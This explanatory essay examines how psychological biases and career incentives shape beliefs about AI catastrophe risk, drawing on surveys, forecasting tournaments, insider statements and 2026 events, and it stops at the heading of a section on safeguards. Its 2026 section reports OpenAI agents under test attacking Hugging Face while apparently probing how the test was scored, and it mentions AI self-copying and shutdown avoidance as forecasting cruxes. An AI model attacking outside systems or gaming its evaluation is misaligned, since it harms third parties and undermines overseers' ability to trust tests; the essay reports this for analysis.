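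But a vivid image can also lead people to dismiss the danger. *5 psychological reasons for dismissing x-risks from AGI*, an essay about invented characters, includes a podcast host who can't take the risk seriously because nobody can tell him how it would happen. A reader who commented on the essay, by contrast, found the arguments convincing, but they reminded him of science fiction, and "the conclusion just sounded silly".

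Repetition can make a claim seem plausible even when the evidence hasn't changed. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this an "availability cascade". In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) applies the idea to Jacob Coxon's resignation. Coxon's post got more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for a similar post by Jan Leike when he left OpenAI in 2024. The case for worrying about AI hadn't strengthened in proportion. But Lichtenberg points out that a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one.

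### Purpose and loyalty

Someone who believes she is helping to prevent human extinction has a sense of purpose that few jobs can offer. If the desire for that purpose affects her beliefs, it should favour belief in a danger that is serious but preventable. It would therefore explain a 20 percent estimate of the chance of catastrophe better than a 99 percent estimate, although a person who thinks we are almost certainly doomed can still find purpose in warning others. An engineer who thinks her model will cure cancer has a similar sense of purpose, which gives her a motive to believe that the model is safe.

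Loyalty favours whatever a person's friends already believe. The study of video game players suggests that people criticise research more harshly when it threatens their group, and both people who worry about AI risk and people who doubt it have groups to defend. Dislike of the other group could have a similar effect. An invented character in *5 psychological reasons for dismissing x-risks from AGI* hears a frightened podcast host, decides the host is another anxious Luddite, and stops listening to his arguments. A commenter thought this was the most important reason on the list, but nobody has tested whether it is.

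### The comparison with religious apocalypse

Critics sometimes call the fear of AI catastrophe a secular religion. Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writings typically describe a corrupt world that will soon give way to a perfect one, where the saved will live in new bodies. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religious studies scholar Robert Geraci found a similar pattern in popular books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to escape death by moving their minds into machines.

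His main examples were therefore optimists. The anthropologist Beth Singler found both hope and despair in her fieldwork among transhumanists and people interested in superintelligence (*Existential Hope and Existential Despair in AI Apocalypticism and Transhumanism*, 2019). If a resemblance to religion discredits the fear that AI will destroy the world, it should also discredit the hope that AI will save it.

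But the resemblance is hardly evidence against either, because any claim that a technology could end the world will resemble older stories about the end of the world, whether or not it is true. Warnings in 1960 that a nuclear war could destroy civilisation resembled those stories too, even though the weapons were real.

The comparison is more useful for examining particular details. If someone expects AI to bring either extinction or paradise, it is fair to check her arguments to see whether they rule out intermediate outcomes or whether she is repeating a familiar story.

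### Do reminders of death harden opinions?

According to terror management theory, people cope with the fear of death by clinging to their culture's values, so reminders of death should make them defend those values more strongly. Talk of extinction is such a reminder. If the theory is right, an article about AI catastrophe might make a libertarian more hostile to regulation and a socialist more hostile to AI companies, regardless of the evidence it presents.

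The theory's best-known prediction did badly in a large test. *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Cook and colleagues, 2022) tried to repeat a 1994 study in which Americans who had imagined their own death became more pro-American than those who had imagined watching television. The project involved more than 2,000 people in 21 labs and found an average effect of only 0.07 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval −0.03 to 0.17), according to *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science* (Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues).

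Defenders of the theory objected that some labs had recruited too few people, and found a significant effect when they left those labs out. Hoogeveen and colleagues then analysed the data using 45 combinations of rules about whom to include, and most of the results were evidence against the effect.

The theory may still be partly right. *Managing the terror of publication bias* (2025), a review of at least 643 studies, concludes that some of them probably found real effects but that many individual results may be spurious. Rife et al. (2025), in *Registered Replication Report Study 3 from Trafimow and Hughes 2012*, confirmed with 3,447 people that reminders of death bring thoughts of death to mind. This is a much weaker claim than saying that such reminders harden people's opinions, and it gives little reason to use the theory to explain the dispute about AI.

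### Does fear cause the belief or follow from it?

If someone reads the arguments carefully and concludes that AI has a 20 percent chance of killing her children, she has good reason to be afraid. Her fear isn't evidence that she reasoned badly, nor is a sceptic's calm evidence of denial. So a survey that found more fear among people with higher estimates of the danger would not show whether the fear or the estimate came first.

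Experiments on other dangers show that emotions can influence people's judgments of risk. In the months after the terrorist attacks of September 2001, Jennifer Lerner and colleagues randomly assigned 973 Americans to exercises that made them more afraid or angrier. Fear raised their estimates of risk, and anger lowered them. If the same is true of AI, anger at AI companies could make a campaigner less worried about catastrophe, even if it also makes her more outspoken.

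Low mood might also affect beliefs about AI risk. In *Depression is linked to a genuine pessimistic bias*, Dolan (2026) reports evidence that people with symptoms of depression are too pessimistic about good things happening in future. This bias might make them doubt that AI will cure diseases, but the evidence doesn't show that they would overestimate the chance of extinction. Believing that everyone may soon die could also make someone depressed.

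Emotion can also lead people to examine a question they have been avoiding, as apparently happened to Yoshua Bengio out of concern for his children and grandchild. His love for them may have biased him towards alarm, or it may have overcome an earlier bias towards complacency.

Nobody seems to have published a study that tracks fear and estimates of AI catastrophe in the same people over time. Hemesath and Tepe measured people's feelings about AI, but tested their effect on judgments about matters like parking permits and self-driving cars. Researchers could run a better test by showing a random half of the participants a frightening film unrelated to AI, then asking everyone how likely AI catastrophe is. Because the film would contain no information about AI, higher estimates in the group that saw it would have to come from emotion. They wouldn't prove that the frightened group was less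 accurate, though, since everyone might have been too complacent to begin with.

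## Do people in AI say in public what they believe in private?

Nearly everything we know about who fears AI comes from what people say in interviews, surveys and online posts. Some of them may be hiding their real views because of social or professional pressure. The economist Timur Kuran called this preference falsification. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, he accused senior people at the labs of something like it. Pressure could also have the opposite effect, making people in worried circles sound more frightened than they are.

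### How opinion can seem to turn overnight

*Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) tries to explain why some revolutions surprise almost everyone. In September 1977 the CIA considered the Shah of Iran very secure, but 16 months later he fled. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, had privately doubted that it would succeed.

In Kuran's model, a person with private opinion x chooses the public position y that maximizes R(y) + N(y | x). R is what she gains or loses in reputation, and N is the satisfaction of being honest, which shrinks as y moves away from x. R depends on how many people already support each position, so each open dissenter slightly reduces the reputational penalty for the next one. Kuran leaves out the motive of changing the outcome, because one person has little influence in a whole country. That assumption fits a junior engineer at an AI lab better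 than the lab's chief executive.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) used the word "threshold" for the proportion of a group that a person must see join in before she will. Suppose ten researchers at a lab all privately think the lab is moving too fast. The first to say so publicly will lose 10 units of goodwill, and each later speaker will lose one unit less than the one before. Staying silent also makes them uncomfortable, one by 10 units, the next by 9, and so on down to 1. Each speaks once her discomfort is at least as large as the goodwill she would lose. The most uncomfortable researcher speaks first, which lowers the loss for the next speaker to 9, so the second speaks, and eventually all ten do.

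If the second researcher's discomfort were 8 instead of 9, the first would still speak and the penalty for speaking would still fall to 9, but nobody else would be uncomfortable enough to join her. She would look like a lone eccentric, though all nine of her colleagues agree with her. If the company then promised to go easier on critics, and this lowered the penalty by one unit at every stage, all ten would speak. An outsider would see open dissent rise from one researcher in ten to all of them, even though nobody had changed their mind.

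Macy and Evtushenko (2020) explain that even in groups of 100 with nearly the same average threshold, chance variation among members can make cascades stall at very different points. This makes cascades hard to predict, though it is easy to claim afterwards that one happened. Kuran himself warned that once a revolution has exposed hidden conflicts, almost any writer can find a reason why it had to happen.

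Preference falsification is different from pluralistic ignorance, in which people misjudge what others think. In a 1993 study, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found that Princeton students believed other students were more comfortable with heavy drinking on campus than they themselves were. The two often occur together, because people who hide their views mislead each other. But lab staff could all speak honestly and still misjudge their colleagues if the most worried ones talked the most. Publishing an anonymous survey would correct that mistake, but it might not be enough to get someone to speak openly if she already knows her colleagues agree with her and still fears for her job.

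### What insiders say about private fear

LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026) quotes Coxon on the executives and senior researchers who tone down their language for the press: "I hear the same people express fear privately". He didn't name them, so nobody can check his claim. He also had an interest in reporting their fear, since he was trying to persuade the public that the danger is real. People adapt to their company in private too, and a senior researcher might sound more worried with Coxon than with a cheerful colleague.

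The fear itself was hardly a secret. Ghaffary notes that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, had publicly put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 percent, so an employee who says 10 percent is not contradicting him. Criticising the company is probably riskier. If staff are holding something back, it may be their opinion of their employer more than their estimate of the danger. When Evan Hubinger backed Coxon's claim about what AI developers believe, he added that he thought Anthropic was trying its best, while Coxon had said that neither of his former employers was acting responsibly.

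In late September 2026 Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, published video interviews with 12 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving compared humanity's chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of DeepMind put it at 10 percent or more. According to The Jerusalem Post, participants said that their worries were sincere and that labs celebrate people who build new models more than those who urge caution. If labs do this, staff would have a reason to keep quiet even if no one threatened them.

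Palisade admits that its sample isn't representative. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade approached people through its own contacts, that those who agreed to take part mostly had something to say, and that safety teams are over-represented. Palisade had recorded 22 interviews and published 12 of them. It also broadly agrees with Coxon. According to Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale*, one participant, Mary Phuong of DeepMind, told viewers to distrust her because a lab pays her. The interviews show that some staff will describe an extreme danger on camera under their own names, but they can't show how many others agree but stay silent.

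Companies are more guarded in official settings. In October 2026 the New York City Council heard former insiders warn that AI could escape human control. Gioino (2026) reports in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* that four developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, could not tell the council how large the danger was. This may have been preference falsification, but a company has no single belief to hide, and its representative may not know which of her colleagues' estimates to give.

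Government officials may hold back too. In his 2025 essay *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares urged people who fear AI, including those who work in policy, to say so plainly. He argued that listeners notice a speaker's embarrassment, so a person who sounds ashamed of her concern makes it seem shameful. Soares was about to publish a book on the same danger and would have gained if people spoke about it more plainly.

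A confidential survey gives his suspicion some support. Between April and July 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, questioned people who work on American national security. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 40 percent saw at least a 5 percent chance that by 2050 AI would cause a catastrophe that kills at least 10 million people. Few officials say this in speeches. But IST didn't ask a comparable group to answer under their own names, and many respondents may never have had occasion to mention it. They were also more concerned about misuse of AI by America's adversaries, which 72 percent ranked among the top three threats, according to IST's *AI and the Future of National Security*.

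### The price of criticising OpenAI

The clearest evidence of pressure on staff is OpenAI's exit contract. The Information reports that departing employees had to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which forbade them to criticise the company, if they wanted to keep their vested equity. Kelsey Piper, who revealed the terms in Vox in May 2024, wrote that signers couldn't acknowledge that the agreement existed. So when a former employee stayed silent, outsiders couldn't tell whether they had no complaints or had signed the agreement.

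Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly, and he refused to sign. He said the shares he expected to lose made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. After the terms became public, OpenAI dropped them and said it would not cancel anyone's vested equity, so he kept his shares.

His refusal is strong evidence that he meant what he said, since he expected it to make him much poorer. We can infer less about those who signed, because some may have had nothing critical to say and others may have needed the money more. Removing the agreements also leaves other risks in speaking out. *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees*, a paper arguing for stronger legal protection, mentions anonymous surveys in which employees said they feared retaliation.

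### Was the July letter a cascade?

In June 2024 thirteen current and former lab employees, six of whom withheld their names, called for a "right to warn" the public about AI. In late July 2026, according to Ghaffary, more than 1,000 staff from all the major AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition calling for a mechanism to slow AI development. An obvious explanation, based on Kuran's theory, is that many staff had wanted this for years and finally felt safe saying so alongside many others. A letter is also a good way to start a cascade, because nobody has to go first if the organisers keep the names private until they have enough of them.

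But earlier that month, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and the incident may have changed what people believed. In the example of the ten researchers, if the penalty for speaking stays the same but an alarming incident makes each of them one unit more uncomfortable with silence, all ten speak, just as they do when the penalty falls. We can't tell from the number of signatures whether the penalty fell or concern rose, and both may have happened.

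Conformity could explain some signatures, because signing a letter that the boss likes does an employee no harm and may help her career. Amodei and Sam Altman publicly called for slower progress in September, too late to explain the signatures in July, but managers could have signalled their approval inside the companies earlier. The request was also fairly comfortable to support, because an employee could back a mechanism to slow the whole industry without accusing her own company of anything or asking it to stop alone.

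The timing makes the incident a likely trigger, but the dates of individual signatures would be better evidence. If the incident was the trigger, signatures should jump at every lab at about the same time. In a cascade, signing should speed up as people learn how many colleagues have signed. If people were conforming, signatures should jump at one company soon after its leaders show approval. An anonymous survey from before July would help even more, because it could show whether the signatories already held this view.

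The replies to Coxon in September look more like a cascade at first sight. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected warnings that nine people, including Coxon, had posted within 72 hours. Hubinger replied to Coxon's post about what AI developers believe after 83 minutes. About three hours later, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI replied to Hubinger and called the pace of progress "frankly terrifying". Nolan points out that people had resigned from labs with similar warnings before, but that this time important staff who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed.

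But Altman and other OpenAI leaders had voiced alarm only days before Coxon did, according to VandeHei and Allen's *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), so speaking out had probably already become less risky. Some people also seem to have changed their minds. A few hours before Coxon resigned, Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, wrote that he was asking himself "for the first time" whether things were moving too fast, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026). If he was telling the truth, he hadn't been hiding that worry for years.

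### Do some people exaggerate their fear?

Kuran's theory applies to people who hide doubts about AI risk as well as to those who hide alarm. As it became clear that the Shah would lose, many of his supporters joined Khomeini's side, though some presumably still preferred the Shah. If alarm becomes the normal opinion at a lab, an employee with doubts may likewise pretend to agree. The pressure to do so could be stronger in parts of the AI safety field, where the same people may be a researcher's colleagues, friends and funders.

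There is little direct evidence that people in AI exaggerate their fear in public. Nobody at a lab seems to have publicly admitted to it, but we would expect that whether or not people exaggerate, because someone who admitted to overstating the danger would sound like a liar and might upset her friends. Admitting to having understated it, by contrast, sounds brave and makes her present warning more persuasive.

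Some people who have worked at OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind doubt that AI will cause mass deaths, according to Mesazhi's *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë*, which relays a BBC report. A few reacted to the latest warnings with "Lol". One former OpenAI employee who knew Coxon thought the new fear was exaggerated because it lacked detail and evidence. The report doesn't name him. He may have wanted to avoid a quarrel with former colleagues, though people ask for anonymity for many reasons.

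These doubters show that Coxon was generalising when he wrote that "the people building AI" believe it could kill everyone, but not that anyone who issued warnings was insincere. Rishub Jain, who worked at DeepMind for seven years, told the BBC that the idea was old and that staff hadn't suddenly started believing it. If he is right, the idea may have surprised the public more than it surprised staff.

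### How to measure the gap

Coxon and the people who laugh at him all have a stake in what they report about private conversations. An anonymous survey would be better evidence, but it has to convince staff that nobody can identify them while checking that they work at a lab. AIWI, a nonprofit that campaigns for employee protections, has designed such a survey for staff at six companies. AIWI promises to collect no metadata, and screens out impostors with questions about trivial details that only insiders would know. But it says it will monitor "metadata on survey completion", which might worry a cautious employee. The survey questions are mainly about raising concerns and barriers to speaking up, so the answers may not reveal how likely staff think a catastrophe is.

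Researchers could measure the gap by promising anonymity to a random half of a lab's staff and telling the other half that their names would appear beside their answers. Any difference between the two groups' average estimates would suggest that publicity changes what people say. But the people with the most to hide would probably refuse to answer under their names, which would make the gap look smaller than it is. A small gap also wouldn't prove that incentives are harmless. In the experiments on auditors, people's public and private judgments agreed because the conflict of interest had affected both.

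A list experiment protects people better because they never answer the sensitive question directly. Researchers show one random group four harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. A second group sees the same four plus a fifth, such as "My employer is taking unacceptable risks with human survival". If the first group agrees with 1.8 statements on average and the second with 2.2, about 40 percent of staff agree with the fifth.

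The method is imprecise because the harmless statements add a lot of noise. With 200 people in each group and a standard deviation of about one statement, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from roughly 20 to 60 percent. Narrowing it to 5 points either side would take more than 6,000 people, which is more than Anthropic employed in September 2026. The method also estimates only the share of people who agree with a statement, so it can't distinguish someone who thinks extinction is 5 percent likely from someone who thinks it is 50 percent likely.

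Private choices, like those the mortgage bankers made about their own homes, are harder to fake than public statements. Staff who expect a catastrophe might save less for retirement. But a 10 percent chance of extinction over the next decade should affect a decision to save for ten years only about as much as a one-percentage-point cut in the annual return, and researchers would struggle to detect an effect that small. Staff might also stop saving because they expect AI to make everyone rich, or save more because they expect to lose their jobs to it. Internal messages could be more revealing, as they were at Exxon, but outsiders usually see them only after a lawsuit or a leak, and whoever releases them may have picked the most damaging ones.

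## Do optimists and pessimists read the same AI news differently?

Even people who are honest about their views on AI can draw opposite lessons from the same event. One explanation is biased assimilation, the tendency to judge evidence as stronger when it agrees with what one already believes. The best-known demonstration is an experiment about the death penalty.

In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper recruited 48 Stanford students, half of them supporters of the death penalty and half opponents. Each student read about two fictional studies of whether the death penalty deters murder. One compared murder rates in the same states before and after they adopted it, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. One study found a deterrent effect and the other found the opposite. The experimenters swapped the results for half the students, so neither method always favoured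 the same side. Students still thought the study that agreed with them was more convincing and better conducted.

By the end, supporters said they had become more favourable to the death penalty and opponents said they had become more opposed. Later studies have supported this polarisation less well than the biased ratings. The students had reported how much they thought their views had changed, which may differ from how much they actually changed. Someone who has just spent half an hour finding faults in a study they disagree with may feel more certain without having changed their mind much. When Arthur Miller and colleagues repeated the experiment in 1993, they found the biased ratings again, but no general polarisation when they compared people's attitudes before and after reading. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock later ran three large survey experiments, one of them on the death penalty,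 in which people on both sides tended to shift their views in the direction of the evidence they saw.

### How one event can push two people apart

Polarisation can also happen without bias. Ana and Ben, who both read a report on a dangerous AI system, disagreed about the report's quality but moved towards its conclusion, because it had the same likelihood ratio for each of them. But people can move in opposite directions on the same evidence if they have different expectations about what a dangerous world would look like.

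Suppose an AI company discloses that one of its systems broke out of a test and that the company has contained the breach. Omar, an optimist, thinks AI has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and Petra, a pessimist, puts the chance at 70 percent. Omar expects even manageable technology to fail in public now and then. He thinks that if AI were heading for catastrophe, its failures would more often be hidden or get out of hand. Petra thinks manageable systems would hardly ever try to break out.

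| | Omar | Petra |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe before the news | 20% | 70% |
| Chance of such a breach this year if AI is heading for catastrophe | 40% | 30% |
| Chance of such a breach this year if it isn't | 50% | 10% |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.8 | 3 |
| Chance of catastrophe after the news | 17% | 88% |

The gap between them grows from 50 to 71 percentage points, though both have applied Bayes' theorem correctly and neither has a preferred answer. Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp showed in 2014 that many cases of polarisation could arise this way.

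Omar and Petra could still be biased, because a motive could have shaped their initial expectations. But those expectations also determine how they should respond to other evidence. If Petra thinks a breach is three times as likely in a dangerous world, a year without one should lower her estimate from 70 percent to about 64. If her estimate rises after every breach and doesn't change after every quiet year, she is counting only the evidence for her side. As *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) points out, Bayesians shouldn't be able to predict which way they will update.

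Suppose Omar thinks the chance of a breach this year that the company fails to contain is 11 percent if AI is heading for catastrophe and 1 percent if it isn't. He is then also committed to raising his estimate of catastrophe from 20 percent to about 73 percent if such a breach happens. If it happens and he finds a reason to stay near 20 percent, the evidence probably wasn't what reassured him earlier.

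Bias is easier to detect by comparing a person's reactions to different events than by looking at one reaction alone. A sceptic who says that only a real incident would worry him, and then says after one occurs that it would need to have caused casualties, has shifted his standard. A campaigner who reads the methods section of every reassuring study but repeats alarming ones from the headline is scrutinising only one side's evidence. Both habits are hard to detect in people who never say in advance what would change their minds. People can have good reasons to change their standards, such as discovering that a test was faulty, but they should then apply the new standard to old results as well.

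### Eight weeks of argument

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project in April and May 2023 in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk to work out why. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, and two subject experts. The 11 concerned participants were all subject experts, suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Over eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

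The median sceptic initially put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.10 percent and finished at 0.12 percent. The median concerned participant went from 25 percent to 20 percent. Many participants didn't attribute their changes to arguments from the project. The institute's larger tournament in 2022 had a similar outcome. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that the organisers had hoped discussion and cash prizes for accuracy would bring experts' and superforecasters' estimates closer together, but on most risks this didn't happen.

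The two groups changed their odds of catastrophe by similar factors. The sceptics' odds rose by a factor of 1.2, and the concerned group's fell by a factor of 1.33. Over the whole project, each group therefore moved about as much as one weak piece of evidence for the other side would justify. The concerned group moved much further in percentage points, five against a fiftieth of one, but percentage points are misleading so close to zero.

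The participants could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap. Both groups gave AI about a 90 percent chance of outperforming people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant areas by 2100. But they disagreed about how soon AI would be far beyond human abilities, how often such systems would develop goals that might lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would still be difficult, and how well society would respond. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer, with the concerned group giving a 40 percent chance of severe harm from AI and the sceptics 30 percent.

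These forecasts often depended on broader assumptions. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. They also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps.

A reader of the summary on the Effective Altruism Forum suspected the concerned group of bias because its members, if right, may be among the most important people in history, whereas a superforecaster would lose little by raising an estimate from 0.1 to 2 percent. This describes the concerned group's incentives reasonably well but understates the sceptics'. Superforecasters have earned their reputations partly by trusting past frequencies over dramatic stories, and it could be uncomfortable for them to accept that this habit fails on such an important question.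 Organisers also chose the two groups because they disagreed, so selection accounts for the size of the original gap.

The lack of movement is consistent with participants protecting their beliefs, but also with those beliefs resting on assumptions that eight weeks of conversation can't test. Both groups said it would be highly informative to learn whether their own peers changed their minds, which suggests social influence. This could be loyalty, but it is also sensible to pay attention when well-informed people change their minds.

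Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers by 2030 would change their beliefs the most. A strong crux for both groups was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Theory didn't usually persuade the sceptics, but they said real demonstrations would shift their views. The concerned participants would be less worried if years passed without any. Even so, one of the best cruxes was expected to close only about 5 percent of the gap between the groups.

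### Arguments on a podcast

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) came to a similar diagnosis in *Why They Disagree*, first posted in December 2025, without bringing anyone together. They used AI models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast had said about AI into conclusions and supporting premises. The models then compared each optimistic argument about existential risk with each pessimistic one by a different speaker. The conclusions contradicted each other in 82 percent of the 9,182 pairs.

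For each contradiction, the models looked for the root disagreements, those that would remain if the others were resolved. On average, 40.1 percent of the roots were about cause and effect and 25.7 percent were forecasts. Current facts accounted for 19.0 percent, though facts made up 38.6 percent of the premises. Only 11.1 percent of the roots were about values. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether a world with many well-behaved AI systems could recover from a catastrophic failure.

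Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments, and both accepted 196 without reservation. That is good evidence that the models reported the guests' arguments accurately, but weaker evidence that they sorted the disagreements correctly. The guests of one podcast also aren't a fair sample of either camp.

The study does not address why the guests believed their premises, and motivated reasoning could easily produce the same pattern. Someone who wants to feel safe is more likely to find it plausible that AI will improve slowly, or that engineers will have time to fix what goes wrong, than to decide that he doesn't mind extinction. Kunda thought people need a plausible case for what they want to believe, and such a case is easier to build from forecasts and causal claims than from facts anyone can look up.

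### Three events of 2026

In July, OpenAI agents under test attacked Hugging Face, which is close to the kind of demonstration that sceptics in 2023 had asked for. Amodei treated the attack as a warning of worse to come, while someone who regards AI as a normal technology can reply that the damage was limited. Petra and Omar would have said much the same, so neither reading is in itself a sign of bias.

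Some details are awkward for each side. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. If Omar was reassured because he expects companies to catch their own failures, this incident should reassure him less. But METR's investigation concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored, which is very different from trying to take over the world, though a system can do great harm without seeking power. A sceptic could fairly say that this wasn't the power-seeking he had in mind, but the objection would be more convincing if he had described beforehand what would count. The institute could ask its original 22 participants what they would count.

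In September the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve. The model scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9 percent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what stays in the model's context. OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the test. The foundation uses the 62.7 percent score to compare Astra with other models, and said it wasn't claiming that Astra was artificial general intelligence.

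The higher score, 99.9 percent, suits both a company selling the model and a campaigner who wants people to fear it, while the lower one, 62.7 percent, suits anyone who thinks AI is overrated. Scores from March, when the test came out, can help show whether either side has shifted its standard. The best models then scored about half a percent on the standard harness. A sceptic who cited those results as proof of AI's limits should also accept the 62.7 percent since achieved on the same harness. An enthusiast who compares half a percent with 99.9 percent is counting a change of harness as progress. Even the fair comparison shows an enormous improvement in six months, though neither score measures whether anyone can control the model.

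The third case is METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. In June METR gave three values instead of one and cautioned that they weren't robust. People can then pick whichever value fits the trend they expected. To avoid this, they would have to choose a method before seeing the results and use it for earlier models too. Someone who has always used METR's main figure and suddenly prefers another should explain why.

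Some forecasters have been relying on other measures. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid progress, now combines three ways of forecasting when AI will be able to automate coding. One of them uses "coding uplift", roughly how much AI speeds up programming. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) explains that the level of uplift that would correspond to full automation is much less uncertain than the time horizon that would. METR's own doubts about its longest measurements are a good reason to use other measures, though a critic might call the change moving the goalposts. Readers can also switch between the methods online and see how much the choice affects the forecast, which makes it harder to hide a convenient change.

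Commercial rivalry can produce the same kind of dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute argues in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that machines have caught up with the best human forecasters. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores came from a single exercise in 2024, while the machines have kept improving. Good Judgment has an obvious interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but its objection is correct. A contest against live human opponents avoids this problem. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out chance. The gap had been about 20 points a year earlier, so the institute's conclusion may well be right despite the flaw in its comparison.

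### Whose forecasts came true?

If one camp regularly misreads the news about AI, its predictions should turn out worse. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked 38 predictions from the 2022 tournament. The table shows how much probability each group had given to the actual results for four of them, which were about how well AI would do on difficult tests.

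| What happened | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters, who were also less worried about AI, were further off. All four results reflect the same rapid progress in language models, so together they provide little more evidence than one result would. A single result favours the experts by a likelihood ratio of between 2 and 4, whereas four independent results would favour them by about 65.

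The experts' advantage may also be partly due to luck. Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology, and the experts were further off. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Perhaps specialists tend to expect fast progress in their own field, which helped the experts' forecasts on AI and hurt their forecasts on hydrogen. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy was almost unrelated to how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

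People who fear AI don't seem to exaggerate its short-term progress much either. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey of 421 people. Three-quarters of them saw more than a 10 percent chance that human-level AI would have an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. Their median forecasts were close on most technical tests. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. They overestimated public concern, predicting that 2 percent of Americans would call technology the country's most important problem, when about 0.6 percent did. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later.

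One of their larger technical errors was on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, where they predicted a top score of 62 percent and the actual top score was 82 percent. Based on the few dozen explanations that respondents gave, Epoch thinks this was partly because many expected labs to avoid reporting high scores that might attract scrutiny. The labs may have had that incentive, but they evidently reported high scores anyway.

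More recent forecasts have mostly been too low. In late 2025, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel expected the best AI system to score 14 percent on a set of very hard programming problems in 2026. A model scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader pointed out that this meant solving five of 15 problems, when earlier models had solved three between them. The advance looks smaller by that comparison, but the experts had predicted the score of the best single model, and no earlier model had solved more than one problem.

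People in both camps have also changed their minds in the same direction. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 264 experts and superforecasters twice, about nine months apart, how much AI would affect society by 2040, on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between them. By contrast, the Stanford students' reported views on the death penalty moved further apart. The AI forecasts concern the size of AI's effects, however, not whether they will be good or bad.

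Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive have moved both ways. Of the forecasters whom *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* tracks, only one moved his date closer during 2025, but everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it closer. People determined to be alarmed would probably not have spent a year pushing the date back. They may partly have been following each other, but the AI Futures Project also judged that events were moving about 70 to 90 percent as fast as it had predicted in its own scenario, *AI 2027*.

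These checks don't test the beliefs that most divide optimists and pessimists. A person can predict every benchmark result correctly and still be wrong about whether a far more capable system would turn against people, or whether people could stop it.

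## Which safeguards reduce the effect of incentives on judgment?

Checking old forecasts exposes a bias only after events have shown who was right, which may be too late if the forecast was about a catastrophe. Other safeguards can work earlier. The one with the best evidence is changing who chooses and pays the person making the judgment.

### Changing who pays

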